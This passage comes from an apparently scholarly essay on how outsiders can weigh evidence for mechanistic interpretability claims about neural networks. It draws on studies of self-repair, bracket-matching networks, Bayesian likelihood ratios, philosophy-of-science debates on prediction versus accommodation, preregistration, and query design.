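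Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found that one or two neurons in each model carried slightly over half of its preference for the right verdict. Instead of simply removing a neuron's signal, they varied it by a quantity λ. At λ = 1 the neuron is in its normal state, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the true statement from its false twin, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the twin. Within this range, the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

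E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

The constant own_r is the component's contribution when λ is 0, and the slope γ_r is how strongly it responds to the neuron. Of the 81 components that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 components counterweights. A counterweight already opposes the neuron's signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens, so nothing has to switch on.

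This account is probably incomplete. *Copy Suppression* also describes heads that do little harm in the intact model and start to help after the ablation, through a different process from the two suppressing heads. Ahmad and colleagues chose components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and they acknowledge that the proportion of counterweights is specific to that selection. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when each component is measured separately in the intact model. They found the backups by checking which heads became more important after the name movers were removed.

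The difference between a counterweight and a dormant backup matters to an outsider. If an unusual input weakens the component a claim names, a counterweight would make the output change less than she expected. The text might stay the same, although the token probabilities could still shift. A dormant backup could preserve the answer almost completely, and even the team that made the claim might not know the backup exists.

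These researchers all changed the network's internals, whereas an outsider changes only the input. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model in states that no input would produce, and that some self-repair may be a side effect of this. The studies give a tester good reason to doubt the assumption that nothing compensates, but they don't provide a rate of compensation for her calculation.

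### How doubt about the assumptions changes the likelihood ratio

Let A be the statement that all the assumptions hold. The probability of the predicted result under the claim is then an average over two cases:

P(E | M) = P(E | M, A) × P(A | M) + P(E | M, ¬A) × P(¬A | M).

Suppose the network does what the tester predicts with probability 0.95 if M and A are both true, and with probability 0.1 if M is true but A is false, the same as under the rival. Suppose also that M has a prior probability of 0.20 and that the rival is the only alternative. The table shows what happens as the tester becomes less sure of A.

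| P(A given M) | Ratio if the prediction succeeds | Ratio if it fails | Probability of M after a success | Probability of M after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

When the probability of A falls from 1 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio for a success shrinks by less than half (from 9.8 to 7.2 decibans), so a success is still fairly good evidence. A failure goes from nearly decisive to almost worthless (from −12.6 to −2.8 decibans). Doubtful assumptions therefore protect a claim from refutation more than they weaken the support it gets from successes.

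This happens because the claim and the assumptions together make failure very unlikely. Doubting A cuts the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.525, but it raises the probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.475, more than nine times as high. If M and A together gave the result a probability of only 0.5, the same doubt would instead remove slightly more decibans from a success than from a failure.

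Even odds are not especially pessimistic. Three independent assumptions with a probability of 0.8 each hold together only about 51 percent of the time.

The formula also shows how much a failed prediction should count against M and how much against A, which Duhem's logic leaves open. Someone who gave M a probability of 0.90 and A a probability of 0.50 should still give M about 0.83 after a failure. If M is true, the probability that A held has fallen from 0.50 to about 0.05, so most of the blame goes to the assumptions, as it did with Uranus. Someone who gave M only 0.20 and A 0.90 should lower M to about 0.04.

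The tester has to choose P(A | M) before the test and use it whatever the result. A supporter of the claim may be tempted to treat the assumptions as certain after a success and doubtful after a failure, which would give ratios of 9.5 and 0.53. If the rival is true, successes occur 10 percent of the time, so her average ratio would be 0.1 × 9.5 + 0.9 × 0.53, or about 1.4. The average would be exactly 1 if she had fixed P(A | M) in advance, so her ratios would, on average, overstate the evidence for a false claim.

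The figure of 0.1 for when A fails is also a choice. If a backup head does the same job as the named head, the network will reject `())(` almost as reliably as before. The prediction would then probably succeed even though A fails, but its success would provide very little evidence about the named head.

### The bracket networks on unfamiliar strings

The experiment by Li and colleagues shows how often an assumption about new inputs can fail, and how a correct prediction can come from a wrong idea about components. They trained 270 networks, varying the number of layers from one to three, the number of heads per layer, the random seed and the weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights. Every network got at least 99 percent of new strings right when the strings were like the training data, on which counting and nesting give the same answer.

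The researchers then gave the networks 1,000 strings on which the two rules disagree. Sixty-six networks accepted every string, and 61 of those had a single layer. Only three rejected every string, though 28 rejected at least 90 percent. Most of the others fell between these extremes.

The unexpected third rule appeared in 18 one-layer networks, which accepted strings that began with an opening bracket and rejected those that began with a closing one. They can't have classified ordinary strings this way, because they would have accepted about half of the incorrect ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove unused mechanisms. A researcher could have correctly described how one of these networks classifies ordinary strings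 and still made the wrong prediction about unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues next asked whether they could predict a network's rule from its internals, using only ordinary strings. They looked at where each head attends at the end of a string, just before the network answers. Some heads distinguish positions where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones, which breaks the nesting rule, from positions where they don't. They counted a head as doing this if it did so on at least 80 percent of the strings with both kinds of position.

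These heads came in two main types. Violation-detecting heads attend more to the positions that break the rule. Sign-matching heads attend more to the positions that match the last position in breaking or obeying the rule. Among networks with any such head, 81 percent had only the sign-matching type.

The heads were a good sign of the nesting rule. Of the two- and three-layer networks that had one, 96 percent went on to reject more than half of the unfamiliar strings. But networks could do this without such a head, and about a third of those that rejected more than half had none.

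A check on held-out networks supports a more cautious conclusion. The researchers scored each predictor by the chance that it would rank a random nesting network above a random network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. The heads scored 0.85, but depth, number of heads and weight decay, which can be known without examining a network's internals, scored 0.95. Examining the internals helped most with networks unlike the ones already studied. When the researchers held out every network with a certain combination of depth and weight decay, the score for those settings fell to 0.54, while the heads still scored 0.73.

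### When the prediction is right and the component is wrong

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads carry out the nesting rule by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Networks with violation-detecting heads then rejected fewer of the unfamiliar strings, as expected. But networks with sign-matching heads rejected more of them, so those heads had been making the networks follow the rule less, even though their presence predicted that the networks would follow it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

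The result holds when the researchers sort the heads by their behavior on the unfamiliar strings. When they sort the heads by their behavior on ordinary strings instead, ablating either type tends to make the network follow the nesting rule less. A quarter of the heads that match signs on ordinary strings consistently attend to violations on the unfamiliar ones, so a head's type can change with the input. Heads of both types still predict the nesting rule when sorted by the unfamiliar strings, so the mismatch between predicting the rule and supporting it is real, but it doesn't show that every sign-matching head is harmful.

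Suppose a team had found a suppressing head and claimed that the network uses it to track nesting. A tester who predicted that the network would reject `())(` would probably have been right. Her success would support the claim that the network tracks nesting, which is about the algorithm in a broad sense, but the claim about the head would still be false.

Suppose the algorithm claim has a probability of 0.20, split equally between a version in which the named head implements the algorithm and a version in which something else does. In the earlier example, rejection of the swapped string raised the probability of the algorithm claim to about 0.62. Both versions rise from 0.10 to about 0.31, because the likelihood ratio between them is 1. A successful prediction can make a component claim more probable, but only by supporting the algorithm that the claim shares with its rivals.

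Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. A model should turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could succeed in training by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces an ungrammatical question.

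Fifty-nine models had a head that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. Having the head only weakly predicted that a model would follow the main-clause rule. The published accuracy figures imply that about 76 percent of the models with the head followed the rule, against 67 percent of all the models, which is a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.6. Ablating these heads changed the models' preference for the right auxiliary by less than one percentage point on average, so the heads didn't seem necessary for that preference.

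Self-repair makes this last result hard to interpret, because other components may have compensated. Li and colleagues accept that a negative ablation result is weak evidence against a mechanism. In the bracket networks, equalizing all attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percent on average but substantially changed the answers to unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits may work on familiar inputs and become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. If so, a team that ablates a component only on familiar inputs could wrongly conclude that it doesn't matter.

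### Do causal components predict better?

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to value components with a known causal role. The researchers tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, would answer a question correctly after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a typo or different wording.

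One task asks whether an item's price lies between two others. A sensible algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers first located the internal activity that carries the results of these checks on ordinary questions. For each new question, they copied this activity from the model's run on that question into its runs on old questions, and checked whether the answers changed as the algorithm implies. If they did, the researchers predicted that the model would answer the new question correctly. They call this method counterfactual simulation.

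The researchers compared counterfactual simulation with the model's own confidence and with classifiers trained on other internal activity. On ordinary price questions, a classifier that read the activity at the last token of the prompt scored 0.955, where guessing scores 0.5. When the researchers changed the currency, its score fell to 0.627, while the better version of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten such changes across five tasks.

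The method works less well where researchers know less about the mechanism. On a broad multiple-choice exam, where the questions share little except their format, it had no clear advantage over using the model's confidence. Huang and colleagues also found activity in early layers that had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly, probably because this activity occurs whether or not the model answers correctly.

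These findings are consistent with those of Li and colleagues because the two studies predicted different things. Huang and colleagues predicted which answers a single model would get right, while Li and colleagues predicted which rule each of many networks had learned. A head can be a useful sign of a network's training even if it doesn't produce the network's answer on any particular string.

The third assumption, that a component works the same way, can hold for one input and fail for another with the same logical structure. When the researchers rephrased the sentences in the task with Mary and John, the model's accuracy fell from 98 to 71 percent, and checking whether the mechanism still worked helped predict the errors. A behavioral tester should therefore choose P(A | M) separately for each kind of input, and lower it for inputs unlike those the team used to study the component.

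### Prediction without intervention

Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, so they don't regard the suppressing heads as a defeat. Realists in the philosophy of science hold that a good theory describes things that exist, while instrumentalists ask only that it predict what we observe. On this view, researchers may include nesting structure in their model of a network if it helps them predict the network's answers, even if the heads that reveal the structure don't implement the rule.

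Li and colleagues point out that other sciences rely on correlations too. Geneticists used observation to link red hair to people's response to painkillers. Editing a gene can also mislead, even though it looks more rigorous. One editing method triggers a defense against tumors, so the surviving cells tend to be those with a faulty defense, which distorts studies of cancer. Li and colleagues see no reason why isolating a mechanism in a neural network should be easier.

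Hu and colleagues, by contrast, want researchers who make a mechanism claim to change the information in a network and see whether the later computation changes as expected, because information may be present without affecting the network's answers. But they don't think this is enough. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, its song breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird soon recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts other circuits, so the loss of song doesn't show what the region itself contributes. Hu and colleagues therefore ask researchers to say which operation a component performs, and to predict what an intervention should affect and what it should leave unchanged.

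The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they defend different conclusions. Someone who only wants to predict how a network will treat badly nested strings can use any reliable sign, including a head that works against the rule. But a claim that a certain head carries out the rule is about what causes the answer, and the sign-matching heads show that prediction can't establish it. Hu and colleagues are right that researchers have to intervene to support such a claim.

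Instrumentalism is also harder to practice on a closed model. Li and colleagues could tell which signs were reliable because they could check the answers of hundreds of similar networks. An API user usually has only one model. To test a laboratory's claim about a component, she needs the laboratory's intervention results for the kind of input she plans to use. Without them, a successful prediction mainly supports the algorithm, and she should leave the component out of her conclusion.

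## Whether the claim was built to fit the behavior

Suppose the researchers studying the bracket network notice that after 13 opening brackets in a row, it accepts exactly ten closing ones. They propose that the network keeps a running tally that stops at ten. The proposal fits this result because they chose the number ten to match it. If they then find that the network also accepts exactly ten closing brackets after 15 opening ones, most people would be more impressed, even though the claim fits both results equally well.

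Philosophers say that the claim accommodates the first result and predicts the second. They have argued since at least the 1840s about whether the difference matters. Interpretability researchers face the same question because they usually watch a network do something before they propose how it does it.

### What makes a result novel

The simplest criterion is temporal novelty, which a result has if nobody knew it when the researchers made the claim. This is easy to check but can lead to odd conclusions, as it did with Mercury's orbit.

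In 1973 the philosopher Elie Zahar proposed that a fact is novel if it wasn't part of the problem the theory was meant to solve. But he called Mercury's orbit novel because Einstein had not used it to construct his theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Gardner pointed out in 1982 that these are different ideas and named the second one use-novelty. A result is use-novel for a claim if nobody built the claim to fit it, even if people had long known the result.

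Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, report that philosophers now generally mean use-novelty when they discuss prediction, and that use-novelty is harder to establish than a date. A researcher who already knew what happens after 15 brackets may have let that knowledge influence her without noticing. Gardner therefore suggested counting a result as novel only if the theorist did not know it. Douglas and Magnus's practical rule for unclear cases is to assume accommodation, which earns the result less credit.

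An outsider testing a closed model has an advantage here. If she writes her own prompts after a lab publishes its claim, the lab can't have built the claim to fit her results.

### Reasons to give predictions extra weight

Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly gathers data, adjusts her theory to fit them, and then publicly predicts that an experiment will produce those data. Nearly everyone would call this dishonest. If fitting a theory to known data were as good as predicting new data, it is hard to see what she would gain by lying.

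Patrick Maher illustrated the difference with a coin. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the hundredth toss will be heads. Another person announces the same hundred results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out right. Both now have the same theory and the same evidence from 99 tosses, but we would trust the second person far more about the hundredth.

Maher's reason is that her success is evidence that her method is reliable. Suppose for simplicity that an unreliable method does no better than guessing. The probability of 99 correct guesses is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. Unless we thought a reliable method was almost that improbable to begin with, we should now be nearly certain that she has one. The person who watched the tosses has given us no such evidence.

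Marc Lange noticed that the example depends on the tosses looking random. If they had strictly alternated between tails and heads, we would trust both people about the next toss, because the pattern already shows that the results are connected. A good mechanism claim also connects its consequences, so when it was made matters less than it does for a list of unrelated outputs. A table compiled from a network's past answers gives us no reason to expect any particular next answer.

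Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober attributed the advantage of prediction over fitting known data to the risk of overfitting. Because data contain noise, a curve with enough adjustable parameters can pass through every known point and still predict the next one badly. If a theory predicts new data well, we can infer that it does not overfit the old data.

The Akaike information criterion checks for overfitting directly. It takes the logarithm of the probability that the best-fitting version of a model gives the data, and subtracts one for each adjustable parameter. An extra parameter therefore raises the score only if it makes the data more than e, or about 2.7, times as probable. Hitchcock and Sober think that prediction has no further value once we know that a model satisfies the criterion. Douglas and Magnus object that this covers only the step from data to a pattern in the data.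 A mechanism claim goes further, and nobody knows how to count the parameters in a sentence like "this head picks out the positions that break the rule", so a tester can't use the criterion in place of a successful prediction.

Peter Lipton's explanation is that someone who has to deal with an awkward result may force it into a theory where it doesn't belong and fail to notice the poor fit. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory that burning releases phlogiston proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. The equivalent for a mechanism claim would be proposing a backup head that works only on the one string the claim got wrong.

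### Reasons to doubt it

William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result must be true. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not make much of them. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary." He thought people believe in it because someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has some other reason for it, and that reason makes the hypothesis stronger. If she was only guessing, proposing it before seeing the data adds nothing.

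Keynes and Maher agree more than they appear to. Both treat a successful prediction as evidence about where the claim came from, whether that is a good reason (Keynes) or a reliable method (Maher). A reader who knew everything about the reason or the method wouldn't need this evidence. Readers of interpretability papers rarely know that much, so a successful prediction is still informative to them.

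Ronald Giere was stricter than Maher, arguing that the facts used to build a hypothesis can't support it at all, because they had no chance of refuting it. Colin Howson replied with a counterexample that uses an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws k tickets, putting each one back, finds that r are black, and proposes that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is about r/k. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though she built it entirely from them.

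A tester does the same when she sends the bracket network 1,000 random strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, sees it reject 820, and concludes that it rejects about 82 percent of such strings, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points. This inference is safe because she drew the strings at random and so knows how her sample relates to the rest, but she has no comparable assurance that the network keeps a tally.

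Mayo gives an even simpler example, in which a teacher computes the average of her students' scores on a standardized test and concludes that the class average is that number. Giere would say that the fit was certain no matter what. Mayo replies that this is ambiguous. The teacher would have found some matching average whatever the scores were, but a false average would not have matched the scores. The teacher's conclusion has therefore passed as severe a test as possible, using the same data that produced it.

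Mayo also discusses a less trivial case from the 1919 eclipse, when one set of photographs seemed to contradict Einstein. Astronomers set it aside, arguing that the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. They formed this hypothesis in response to the result, but Mayo thinks the evidence still tested it severely. Robert Hudson disputes this on historical grounds. A tester who blames an unexpected result on a faulty scoring script is in a similar position, except that she can usually correct the script and run it again.

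### Data that set a free parameter

John Worrall's later work offers the most useful account for mechanism claims. He divides a theory into a core idea and free parameters, which are details the core leaves open. For example, the wave theory of light does not give the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. Physicists can shine the lamp through two slits and calculate the wavelength from the bright and dark bands. The bands support the specific theory, with that wavelength, only if there is independent reason to think light is a wave, so they don't support the core idea. Once physicists have set the wavelength, a successful prediction about an experiment with one slit can support both the core idea and the specific theory.

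Sometimes a result follows from a theory's core idea without any adjustment. The planets occasionally seem to move backward across the sky. Copernicus could explain this by the Earth's orbit around the sun alone, because an observer on a moving Earth periodically passes other planets. Ptolemy held that the Earth stood still, so he had to add smaller circles to the planets' orbits and adjust them. The backward motion therefore supported Copernicus's core idea but not Ptolemy's.

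Worrall asks whether anyone needed a result to construct the theory. This helps answer Jarrett Leplin, who could not see how a theorist's hopes and intentions could affect how well evidence supports her theory. Worrall's question is about how the theory and the evidence are related, and he treats what the theorist did with the evidence only as a clue to that relation.

The bracket network's tally is a numerical example of the same point. The core claim is that the tally has a ceiling, and its height is a free parameter. Suppose the core claim has a prior probability of 0.20 and the ceiling is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 13. The only rival is the one from the earlier example, which had a one-in-13 chance of accepting exactly ten closing brackets after 13 opening ones and, independently, a one-in-15 chance of doing so after 15.

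| Stage | Probability under the core | Probability under the rival | Likelihood ratio for the core | Probability of some ceiling | Probability of a ceiling of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | – | – | – | 0.20 | 0.015 |
| Accepts exactly ten after 13 | 1/13 | 1/13 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Then accepts exactly ten after 15 | 1 | 1/15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The first result rules out every ceiling height except ten, but it doesn't make a ceiling any more probable, because the rival predicted the result equally well. If other evidence had already raised the probability of the core claim to 0.90, the same result would have raised the probability of a ceiling of ten to 0.90. This is the conditional support that Worrall describes. The second result supports the core claim because the researchers had nothing left to adjust.

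A team that compared only its finished claim with the rival would calculate a ratio of 13 for the first result and 195 for both. These ratios are correct, but they apply to a claim with a prior probability of 0.015. A team that already has the number ten in mind may easily give the finished claim the core's prior of 0.20 instead.

The calculation doesn't depend on when anyone learned the results. The pair of results has a probability of 1/13 under the core and 1/195 under the rival, so the ratio is 15 in either order.

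Known results do cause Bayesians a technical problem, called the problem of old evidence. Worrall explains in *Philosophy of Science* that a Bayesian who learns E replaces her probability for M with the probability she previously gave M assuming E. If she was already certain of E, the two probabilities are equal, so her confidence in M doesn't change. Clark Glymour concluded in 1980 that, on the Bayesian account, known facts could never support a new theory, although Mercury's orbit clearly supported general relativity.

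Howson's solution was to use the probabilities someone would have had without knowing E. A tester can do this by asking how probable each mechanism would make the behavior. This is hard with a famous behavior such as confabulation, because she has to imagine never having seen a language model make something up.

### What interpretability researchers can adjust

Few mechanism claims have a free parameter as clearly defined as the height of a ceiling. Researchers mostly adjust a claim through the choices they make while developing it.

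A claim about how a model handles a whole task may depend heavily on which prompts the researchers chose to study. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that the circuits found by existing methods depend strongly on the examples used to represent a concept, and often fail to transfer to other kinds of input.

Researchers often label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and choosing a name that fits them, so those passages can't independently test the name. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), a language model does similar work for the components of a circuit. The model's instructions are to base each hypothesis on the earlier observations, never contradict them, and explain why any previous hypotheses failed. This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis, but if the model follows the instructions, the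 hypothesis will always fit the earlier observations, so testing it requires new observations.

Researchers also have to decide which parts of a circuit to drop. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) applied a standard pruning method to a small bracket network and, with a threshold of 0.001, kept six of the eight attention heads. A higher threshold could have removed more heads and made the explanation simpler.

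Finally, researchers choose how to score the circuit. To test whether it can do the job alone, they replace the output of every other component, either with its average or with what it produced on a different input. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, part of an online framework with no named authors, reports that Miller and colleagues tried both methods in 2024 on the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John. With the second method, the circuit's score fell below 0.50, and the verdict changed.

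A team that can choose among five sets of prompts, four thresholds and three scores has 60 possible versions of its analysis, and relabeling features adds more. Even if each choice is reasonable, the team may end up with the version that suits its claim.

It helps to separate the behavior that prompted the study from the predictions the team derived afterwards. Suppose a team had proposed the earlier claim about familiar names after seeing a model decline questions about invented people. The claim was made to fit those refusals, but its prediction about obscure questions on famous people can serve as a test if the team derived it later.

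Trying another hundred invented names would be a weak test, even though nobody has seen the results. Douglas and Magnus distinguish data (particular observations) from phenomena (the stable patterns behind them). The new names would provide new data about a phenomenon the team had already used. They could show that the refusals are reliable, but any rival explanation of the original refusals would probably predict the new ones too.

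### Reporting one success out of twenty

Selective reporting weakens evidence even more than a free parameter does. Suppose a false claim passes each of 20 independent checks with probability 0.1. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. If a team reports only that one check passed, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/0.88, or about 1.14, even if a true claim was certain to pass at least one.

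In general, if a false claim passes each of n independent checks with probability q, the ratio for "at least one passed" cannot exceed

1 / [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ].

| Checks tried | Highest ratio if q = 0.1 | Highest ratio if q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 20 | 1.14 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 1.01 | 2.5 |

Riskier checks remain stronger evidence, but even a check that a false claim would pass one time in a hundred loses most of its value if the team tried 50 like it. A check the team named in advance keeps the value shown in the first row.

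The failures a team leaves out can matter more than the success it reports. Suppose a true claim would pass each check half the time and a false one would pass 10% of the time. The probability of exactly one success in 20 independent checks is about 0.00002 if the claim is true and 0.27 if it is false. The full results therefore count against the claim by about 14,000 to 1, while a published summary that reports only the success seems to support it slightly. Real checks are rarely independent, so the actual ratio would be less extreme.

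Mayo accepts the average of the test scores but rejects claims that someone has picked out in this way. She discusses a study that Leslie Kish described in 1959, which compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, someone searching for strong correlations would probably have found some by chance even if the experiences had no effect. Hitchcock and Sober complained that she was using two definitions of severity, but Mayo maintains that they express a single idea. In both examples, what matters is how often the procedure would lead to a false conclusion, which is almost never for the average but often for the correlations.

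Readers of interpretability papers often can't tell which results would have counted against a claim. An audit in *Position* (2026) found that most of the papers it examined contained no test of falsifiability.

### Fixing predictions in advance

Clinical trial researchers address selective reporting by preregistering their hypotheses, methods and thresholds, which means recording them before collecting the data. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) suggests doing the same for mechanism claims and also preregistering the budget, because a pilot study can predict the budget a conclusive test will need.

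Bugaud proposes a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. The researcher first derives a falsifiable prediction from the mechanism, registers the criterion for success before generating any test data, and tests the prediction blind on new networks. She then intervenes on the mechanism at different strengths, with controls. Last, without readjusting any settings, she checks whether the claim holds in unfamiliar conditions.

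Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. The supposed mechanism involved dimensions of the network's internal state that do not vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the blind predictions scored 0.97, where guessing scores 0.5. At the preregistered cutoff, 97.8 percent of the positive predictions were right, and the predictions identified 92.0 percent of the actual positives. Interventions on the mechanism were disruptive, as expected, in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

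Bugaud reports that 13 of the 15 candidate hypotheses failed their preregistered thresholds, so a reader can allow for selection. If every hypothesis was false and each had a one-in-ten chance of passing, two or more would pass about 45 percent of the time. Passing a threshold would then be weak evidence by itself, and most of the support would have to come from the new networks and the interventions. An API user can at least register a prediction about inputs that nobody has tried.

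McCann's study shows that a preregistered check can still be almost worthless. McCann trained a small transformer on strings with three types of bracket and compared it with a specification of what each part does. McCann set four thresholds for success before the analysis.

| What McCann compared | Threshold | Result | Could the check have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities of specification and network | Average divergence below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | Yes |
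| Weights of specification and network | Mean squared difference below 0.001 | 0 | No |
| Predicted and measured effects of replacing parts' outputs | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9996 | No |
| Predicted and measured losses from ablating parts | Correlation above 0.99 | 0.9997 | No |

Only one of the four checks could have failed, and it missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. McCann reported this as a near miss and did not change the threshold. The other three checks became trivial when McCann changed the plan. McCann had intended to compile the specification from a separate program, but instead used the trained network itself with its parts labelled, so the weights had to match. The planned method of predicting the effects worked badly, with correlations ranging from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical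 identity, apart from a small numerical error.

McCann explains clearly that these passes provide no evidence about the mechanism. The paper is less careful when it calls a change to the training settings the project's only deviation from the plan, because it also describes the new specification, the new prediction method and a sample of ten million instead of the planned hundred million.

The checks were more informative when McCann applied the specification to four other networks trained on the same task. Three passed the check on outputs, but all four failed the check on weights by a factor of at least 264, and the correlations between predicted and measured effects were only 0.52 to 0.69. So networks that behaved almost identically did not share the component effects the specification predicted.

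To explain these failures, McCann proposed that separately trained networks hold the same information in coordinates that differ by a random rotation. The rotation is a very large free parameter, because McCann fits one to each pair of networks, and a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers. On nine separately trained versions of a small language model, Pythia-70m, a dictionary of features from one network could reconstruct most of the activity in another, but only with the fitted rotations.

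McCann also derived a prediction with no adjustable parameters. A random rotation in d dimensions should lie at a distance of about √(2d) from no rotation, which is 32.00 for 512 dimensions. The fitted rotations averaged 31.99. By Worrall's standard, this is better support for the core idea, but the prediction still isn't very risky, because nearly all rotations in so many dimensions lie close to that distance. McCann therefore also compared the angles within the fitted rotations with those of random ones and found no detectable difference.

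Other teams have published fuller records of their failures. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, committed every confirmatory prediction and threshold to version control before the relevant data existed or had been read. Of the seven applicable results it had registered as refutations, two occurred. If a measurement or intervention failed its validity check, the study recorded the prediction as unscorable rather than as a success or failure.

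*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a paper on merging models, lists 14 predictions and how confident the researchers had been in each. Seven held, four failed and three gave mixed results. The researchers kept every version of their plan and marked the one they revised after seeing a result. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) labels its later controls as post hoc and restricts one finding to the original set of texts after an attempt to replicate it on another.

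A researcher who fixes her predictions in advance doesn't always have to fix the number of trials. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) tests mechanism claims with statistics that remain valid no matter when she stops, which would remove the usual objection to collecting data until a result looks good.

Mechanistic Validity reserves its highest grade, "validated", for claims that have produced at least one new quantitative prediction that researchers confirmed after stating it. Worrall would consider this demand for temporal novelty too strict, because an old result can support a claim just as well if nobody needed it to construct the claim. But temporal novelty is easier to check, because a reader can look up when a prediction was made but usually has to take a laboratory's word for which results it needed.

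## Choosing inputs on which the rivals disagree

A tester who has fixed her claim and listed its rivals still has to choose which inputs to give the model. Most inputs won't help her, because every mechanism on the list would produce the same output. She needs discriminating inputs, on which the mechanisms would produce different outputs, and she can work out beforehand how much to expect to learn from each one.

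### What a query is worth in advance

Suppose the claim gives each possible output x the probability p(x), and a rival gives it q(x). If the model returns x, the likelihood ratio in favor of the claim is p(x)/q(x). Ratios from independent queries multiply, so their logarithms add. If the claim is true, each x turns up with probability p(x), and the expected log ratio is

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x)/q(x)],

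where Σ means adding over every possible output. Statisticians call this sum the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the claim and the rival give every output the same probability, and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, which is about 4.3 decibans.

For an illustration, suppose the claim implies that the model answers a certain kind of question correctly 30 percent of the time, and the rival implies 70 percent. The divergence is

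0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.34 nats.

A likelihood ratio of 20 has a natural logarithm of 3.0, so the tester needs about 3.0/0.34, or 9, independent queries to reach it on average. If the claim implies 60 percent instead, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.023 nats, and she needs about 133. Shrinking the gap between the two predictions to a quarter of its width multiplies the number of queries by 15, so it is usually worth spending an afternoon looking for a better input.

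These numbers are averages, and luck matters a lot in small samples. With nine queries in the 30-against-70 case, the ratio passes 20 only if at least seven answers are the ones the claim makes more likely. If the claim is true, this happens 46 percent of the time. With 20 queries, the chance of passing that threshold rises to 89 percent.

If there are several rivals, q is the average of their predictions, weighted by their shares. An input that sharply separates the claim from one rival may not separate it from another, so the tester should also calculate the divergence from each rival individually.

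### Asking the same question again

An API usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, which can be mistaken for the results of separate queries.

Suppose again that the rivals predict 30 and 70 percent correct answers across a class of questions, and that the model always gives the same answer to a given question. A tester asks one question 100 times and gets the same wrong answer 100 times. If she treats the answers as independent, she will report a ratio of (7/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁷. The correct ratio is 7/3, because she has learned the model's answer to only one question.

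If the model's answers are partly random, repeating a prompt measures the probability of each answer to it. This is useful if the rivals predict different probabilities, for example because they differ on whether the model guesses afresh each time. Otherwise, new inputs from the class are a better use of queries. Light rewordings of one question are not much better than repeats, since whatever is peculiar about the question affects them all.

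### Images that divide neural networks

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, found a way to automatically make inputs that distinguish rival models. They wanted to know which of several neural networks recognizes images most like people do. Ordinary test images couldn't settle this, because well-trained networks label nearly all of them correctly. A network might also agree with people about most photographs for the wrong reason. It could tell pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, since owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

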